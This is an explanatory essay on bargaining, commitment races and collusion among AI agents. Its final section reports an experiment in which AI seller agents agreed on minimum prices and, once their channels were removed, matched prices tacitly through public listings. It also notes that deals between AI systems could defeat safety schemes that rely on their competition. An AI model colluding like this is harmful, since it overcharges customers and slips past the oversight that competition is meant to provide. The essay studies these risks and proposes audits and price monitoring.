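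Madmon and Tennenholtz say that mediation isn't always necessary and that researchers should work out when it is. This is their reply to the objection that markets may correct themselves, while a clumsy mediator could stifle experiments. Another objection is that mediation can hurt a party that was doing well, or a firm outside the game. They answer that designers should include such parties in the model and could require that nobody ends up worse off. The ban on the price tool would not meet that requirement.

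### Racing to commit

Commitments can also make conflict more likely. In the earlier game of chicken, both agents get 6 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, it gets 10 and the other gets 3. An agent that can prove it will insist gets 10, so each has an incentive to commit first. If both commit before either learns that the other has committed, both get 0.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how such a race could unfold between two advanced AIs. Before they bargain, each can restrict what it will later accept. If one has committed to take at least 50% of a resource and the other at least 70%, they can't agree, and each does what it planned to do without a deal, which may be to fight. An agent might also refuse to look at the other's commitments. A commitment to a high demand works only if the other side knows about it, so an agent that visibly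 isn't looking gives its rival less reason to make one. But the rival may also refuse to look, and then neither learns about the other's demands in time.

Agents can avoid both making rigid demands and giving in to whoever commits first. They can commit to a program that takes account of the other's program, as in Tennenholtz's model, or they can commit in small steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which two players take turns giving up options, and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. This requires ordering the steps so that neither side ever gains by stopping, which isn't always possible.

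Safe Pareto improvements are another proposed answer, and DiGiovanni counts them among the most promising ways to prevent conflict between AIs. They change what happens when bargaining fails, so that no side ends up worse off than it would have been without the change, however the agents would have bargained. The agents may still make incompatible demands, but the result does less damage.

Making conflict less harmful can leave both agents worse off, as the game of chicken shows. Suppose neither agent can commit first, and each insists with probability 4/7, which makes the other indifferent between insisting and yielding. Each then gets about 4.3 on average. Now suppose the developers make a crash less harmful, so that two agents that insist get 2 each instead of 0. If the agents take this into account, each insists with probability 4/5, because insisting is less dangerous, and the average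 falls to 3.6. If they instead keep choosing as though a crash still gave them 0, the average rises to about 4.9.

A safe Pareto improvement therefore has to leave the agents' bargaining unchanged, and each side has to be able to check that it does. One of DiGiovanni's examples is software that keeps an agent's original demands separate from the rule for renegotiating them. Another is training an agent to have a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that it cares about as much as the thing it wants to protect, so that opponents threaten that goal instead. Both methods reduce the harm when agents fail to agree, but they don't settle who gets what.

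DiGiovanni's model covers two agents whose commitments are fully credible, and it leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. Present-day agents can't prove to one another that they will keep their commitments. The race to commit first is a reason for developers to agree on rules for their agents' commitments before the agents can make credible ones.

### Deals that harm outsiders

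An outcome that is good for every agent in a game can be bad for everyone else. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, resold it and tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards 10, because any seller can win customers by charging slightly less than the others.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round, when one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

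The sellers coordinated successfully at their customers' expense. The tools that help agents keep a promise to repair a security hole would also help them keep a promise to overcharge. A cartel with a contract that fines any agent for cutting its price would be more stable than a cartel that depends on talk. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion for this reason. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems, so a deal between the systems could defeat the safeguard.

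Competition law already forbids firms to fix prices, but it is harder to enforce when agents can do this without exchanging messages. Published strategies would help investigators, who could read a program and see that it copies a rival's price. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this kind of auditing as an advantage of open programs. Platforms could also restrict which binding agreements agents can make. For example, a shared workspace could enforce agreements about who edits which file or when everyone switches to a new component, but not agreements that mention prices. Agents could still match prices through public listings, as Anthropic's did, so somebody would have to monitor prices as well as messages.
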